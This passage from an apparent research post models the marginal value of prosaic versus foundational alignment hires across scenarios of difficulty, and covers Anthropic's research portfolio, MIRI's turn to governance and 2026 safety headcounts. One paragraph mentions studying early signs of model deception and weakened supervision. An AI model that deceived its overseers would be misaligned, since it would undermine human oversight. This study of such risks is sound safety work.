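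| Average of the values in each world | 0.00119s | 0.00689s | 5.8 |

The shortcut overstates the value of a prosaic hire by about 35% and gives a foundational hire only a third of its true value. Foundational work is most useful in the hard world, but the shortcut divides its weight by a headcount four times as large as the hard world's.

Averaging the number of recruits needed for a given benefit is also a mistake. At these rates, a benefit of 0.1s takes 115 foundational recruits in the easy world and about 8 in the hard one. The average of 61 implies that each recruit is worth 0.0016s, less than a quarter of the correct figure. A donor decides how many people to fund and is uncertain about the benefit, so the donor should average the benefit per person.

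### When the hard world is also less tractable

The ratio of 5.8 depends on s being equal in both worlds. If progress in the hard world is a tenth as tractable and the same amount is at stake, a foundational hire is worth only about 1.2 times as much as a prosaic one.

| s in the hard world, relative to the easy world | Prosaic hire | Foundational hire | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00151s | 0.01334s | 8.8 |
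| 1 | 0.00119s | 0.00689s | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.00090s | 0.00108s | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.00087s | 0.00050s | 0.6 |

Here s is the easy-world value. The ratio changes so much because the two hires get most of their value from different worlds. When s is the same in both worlds, the hard world supplies 94% of the expected value of a foundational hire but only 27% of the value of a prosaic hire. Cutting s in the hard world to a tenth therefore removes 84% of the foundational hire's value and 24% of the prosaic hire's.

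A tenfold difference is plausible. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability spans around two to three orders of magnitude in practice. That range is across different problems rather than between two beliefs about one problem, but it suggests that a factor of ten is not extreme.

Someone who lowers their estimate of tractability in the hard world should also ask whether more is at stake there. In the earlier example, the higher stakes outweighed the lower tractability, and s doubled. The first row of the table then applies, and foundational work is almost nine times as valuable.

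With equal s, the foundational hire is worth more than the prosaic one unless the hard world has a probability below about 7%. If s in the hard world is a tenth as large, the threshold rises to a little over 40%. People may therefore agree about the next hire even if they disagree about the odds, or disagree about it only because they have different views of tractability.

These comparisons concern only the next hire, and each person added to foundational work contributes less than the one before. If a planner could assign all 600 people freely and the easy and hard worlds were equally likely, the best number in foundational work would be 584 with s the same in both worlds, or 80 with s a tenth as large in the hard world. The 584 is so high partly because a foundational researcher is assumed to keep half their value in the easy world. If they kept only a tenth, the best numbers would be 318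 and 32, and 32 is fewer than the 50 people already there. In practice, nobody could move hundreds of people into foundational work, because few are qualified.

### Anthropic's portfolio

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic chose to spread its research across scenarios of alignment difficulty because it argued that even the near future of AI is very hard to predict. It aims mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it expects safety research to make the most difference. It also wants to be able to raise the alarm in pessimistic scenarios and to do work that would still be useful in optimistic ones.

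The case for the middle can be put in terms of s. In the easy world little risk remains to remove, and in the hardest one research removes very little of it. These numbers are invented:

| Scenario | Remaining risk | Share removed by doubling useful effort | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 20% | 0.2 points |
| Intermediate | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| Pessimistic | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |

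If the three scenarios are equally likely, 87% of the expected benefit of a doubling comes from the intermediate one. But if a doubling removed 2% of the risk in the pessimistic scenario, or 1.8 percentage points, the pessimistic and intermediate scenarios would matter almost equally. The argument therefore depends on research achieving almost nothing in the pessimistic scenario.

In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable. Soares's view doesn't fit that scenario, because he thinks the right research could succeed but almost nobody is doing it. His view is closer to what Anthropic calls a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world might concentrate its efforts on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. A donor who thinks this scenario is likely could accept Anthropic's reasoning and still put much more into foundational work than Anthropic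 does.

#### Views inside the company

After Anthropic published the statement, a reader asked how likely the company considered each scenario. Olah did not want to give an official distribution, but he thought staff views averaged out to a nearly uniform spread across the scenarios, because no real empirical evidence yet favoured any of them. Some colleagues were very pessimistic and others optimistic, and they often debated the question, but he thought they broadly agreed on taking the whole range seriously. He called a roughly one-in-three chance that the pessimistic scenario is true "absolutely terrifying".

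An even spread of beliefs did not produce an even spread of work. Olah said that Anthropic's research was at that time in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios, and gave three reasons:

- Progress was easier there. One might, for example, raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%.
- Researchers learn from trying the obvious methods first. A colleague described starting with the "dumbest" way to solve alignment, which was prompting, and then moving to the second dumbest, fine-tuning.
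- In many pessimistic scenarios, easy methods appear to work and then fail subtly or abruptly. To study that failure, researchers first need models trained with those methods.

His main hope for the pessimistic scenarios was to recognise them in time and produce evidence that would persuade the rest of the world. He described interpretability as a risky way to try to do this. Another approach was to look for early signs of deception, since a model may try to deceive people before it is good at it. Researchers could also deliberately weaken a model's supervision and study whether misalignment develops. He expected Anthropic to start more such projects as it made progress on the easier scenarios.

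Olah's first reason is sound marginal reasoning only if the gain is Anthropic's own contribution. One reader pointed out that a full calculation would also consider how neglected each kind of research is. If other companies would have developed the same methods anyway, much of the ten-point gain would have happened without Anthropic.

#### Objections to the portfolio

Alignment strategies can interfere with each other in a way that assets in a financial portfolio usually don't. One critic in the same discussion argued that training ever larger models is reasonable if alignment is easy but very risky if dangerous abilities can appear abruptly. A company can't hedge between these cases, because it must either train such a model or not. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* makes the more general point that some strategies that are necessary in an easy scenario could cause an existential catastrophe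 in a hard one.

The critic also complained that a uniform spread of beliefs leaves too much room for interpretation. If an action looks unwise in one scenario, its defenders can point to another in which it makes sense. Even Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenario gives the company a reason to keep building frontier models, because it expects that only experiments on large models can show convincingly that they are dangerous. The critic thought Anthropic had said too little about how it would raise the alarm or what would commit it to doing so. Anthropic could answer this objection by stating in advance which results would change its plan.

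Suppose several companies estimate the difficulty separately, and their estimates are right on average but vary at random. The most optimistic company will have the fewest doubts about building more powerful models, and the others may feel they have to keep up. The industry could then act as if alignment were easier than the average company believes.

Commercial incentives push in the same direction. Anthropic acknowledges that its techniques for training well-behaved models are often "economically valuable", though it says they don't have to be. Work that is useful in optimistic scenarios tends to improve current products, while evidence that nobody should build the next model would hurt sales. Even a company that sincerely gave each scenario equal probability would find it easier to hire for the optimistic-scenario work. These incentives are a reason to suspect a bias toward that work,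 but Olah's three reasons would also explain a heavy investment in easier methods, so we can't infer the motive from the allocation alone.

Olah has suggested a rule that would limit the lean. He would support any method beyond the "present margin of safety research", meaning one that reduces the risk in some scenarios and nobody would otherwise work on. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* adopts the idea but questions whether it is the right response to the uncertainty, since inadequate methods may do harm. Under Olah's rule, Anthropic should judge its portfolio by what it adds to the research others are already doing. A company that spreads its staff evenly across scenarios may add very little if every other company already covers the easy ones.

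### Recruiting researchers or slowing AI

Some people respond to the small number of alignment researchers by recruiting technical researchers, as *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* recommends. Others give up on a technical solution arriving in time, and MIRI moved towards this view.

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. It began in 2000, aiming to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible and assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, and from 2017 on a new research programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

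In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI now gave policy and public communication priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If they would not, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Bourgon also wrote that the field was "mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties" or assuming those difficulties away, and that MIRI had not made much progress either.

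Bourgon said MIRI made the change because "our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined" and because the public and policymakers had responded better than MIRI expected. For example, a US senator had opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but he knew of no plan that looked more likely to work. The low value MIRI gives to existing research therefore explains only part of its decision, since better political prospects would have made policy more attractive even if the field had been twice as useful.

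MIRI sounded no more hopeful in its end-of-year update, which said progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). It considered extinction or something similar extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research, but it continued to support some alignment research.

#### What has to be true for a low count to favour governance

A simple calculation suggests that a low count, taken alone, favours recruitment over delay. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away and the field stays the same size. Delaying superintelligence by one year adds a tenth to the useful research people can do beforehand, whatever the headcount. The table shows how many recruits would add as much if they all started now.

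| World | Adjusted headcount | Foundational recruits | Prosaic recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 575 | 115 | 58 |
| Hard | 77.5 | 8 | 155 |

In the hard world, eight foundational researchers would match a year's delay, so recruiting them looks attractive. But if the only people available would do prosaic work, it would take 155 of them, more than in the easy world. A low count is therefore a reason to prefer delay if suitable recruits are scarce. Delay also becomes more attractive if the research has to happen in sequence, because extra researchers can't develop later ideas until someone has worked out the earlier ones.

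Soares and Yudkowsky go further and, according to the strategy update, think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would rather people enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. On that view, almost no present recruit would have a high weight. A reader of the update replied that such technology is probably decades away, while extremely dangerous AI may be only a few years away, so the plan would require a very long delay.

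Someone may also turn to governance because it makes technical research more valuable. Bourgon doubted that alignment research would produce results soon enough unless policy gave it more time. If so, the two kinds of work depend on each other, and a donor could sensibly fund both. A commenter made a similar argument about research on uploading minds, saying that if a pause is likely to be short or fragile, the researchers who would use it should start training beforehand. The same applies to alignment, because a two-year pause would achieve little if the field spent it finding researchers.

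#### Disagreement about the change

One member of MIRI's staff dissented in the update, arguing that research was the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted MIRI to do technical work that could support safety standards, drawing partly on its experience with agent foundations. They also expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by persuading company leaders and researchers than by seeking regulation. A commenter outside MIRI feared that the new strategy would fail politically and discourage people from doing technical research. Discouraging researchers would be especially harmful if the low count were correct, because losing ten theorists would shrink a field of 77.5 by about 13%, compared with about 2% for a field of 575.

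MIRI's new work partly spans the two fields. In its newsletter, Harlan Stewart announced a technical AI governance team that would study how regulation could work in practice and advise policymakers. The team began with two people, including Peter Barnett. Two years later, he and Nguyen pointed out in *PSA* that neither of them worked on alignment. Barnett's career is at least consistent with the view that a field can be a worse choice than another for the next person even when very few people work directly on its problem.

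The right balance also changes with the difficulty, as does the purpose of governance. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* suggests the following:

| Difficulty | Technical work | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Existing methods are enough | Prevent misuse and manage economic and geopolitical effects |
| Upper end of easy | Keep systems from pursuing oversimplified goals | Correct the incentives that lead companies to set such goals |
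| Intermediate | Oversight, interpretability and AI assistance | Give leading projects time to use these methods |
| Very hard | Tests that show how hard the problem is | Build support for stopping |

Governance has a role at every level of difficulty, so it appeals to people who are unsure how hard alignment is. But its tasks also conflict. A law that helps the leading company stay ahead would be useful if that company needed time to align its systems, but could be disastrous if nobody should be building them.

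Transformer reported that Garriga-Alonso left AI safety. Like MIRI, he moved away from technical alignment, but he did so out of optimism. Neither decision follows from the number of people in the field.

### Reporting a count by scenario

A report can avoid these problems by giving the nominal count with its date and inclusion rule, the weight for each kind of work, and a separate total for each difficulty scenario. Readers could then supply their own probability for each scenario.

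The most recent published staff count is in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, from March 2026. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public sources such as LinkedIn and company websites, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It defined safety work broadly, including information security, protection of users' mental health, bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. The count covers only these four companies and doesn't divide people by kind of work.

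McAleese's 2025 list covers the rest of the field. It has 604 people, 85 of whom work at three of the same companies. Replacing those 85 with the newer 373 gives a nominal count of 892. This total is rough because the two sources use different rules and dates. The weights below are illustrative.

| Kind of work | People | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the four companies, unsorted | 373 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
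| Safety of language models and reinforcement learning | 96 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Interpretability and evaluations | 182 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous, AI security and all other areas | 229 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| **Adjusted headcount** | **892** | **683** | **440** | **83** |

Anyone who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate. A second table can then show how much useful effort one more person would add in each scenario.

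| New hire | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of language models and reinforcement learning | 0.15% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| Interpretability and evaluations | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0.24% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 0.07% | 0.11% | 1.20% |

If the three scenarios are equally likely and s is the same in each, the theorist is worth about 2.6 times as much as the interpretability researcher. With the invented risk reductions from the portfolio example, the interpretability researcher is worth about 17% more than the theorist. Both calculations use the same headcounts and weights, but the order changes because the portfolio example assumes that research achieves very little in the hardest scenario.

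The report should also cover where new people are going, because they may not divide among kinds of work as current researchers do. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collected projects and mentors from four training programmes, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled them by research theme. Garg regards each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. Such a breakdown can show a change of direction years before staff numbers do, though many fellows may later work on something else.

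The largest row in the count is also the hardest to weight. Anthropic told Mint that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its employees work on reducing the risks from advanced AI, since safety is part of all its key teams' work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also considered the estimates too low, but none of the three companies gave its own figure. If the true number at Anthropic were twice as high, the adjusted headcount would rise by 95 in the easy scenario but by only 6 in the hard one. Learning what the 373 people already counted work on could matter more to a pessimist. If their average weight in the hard scenario were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the adjusted headcount in that scenario would rise from 83 to 139.
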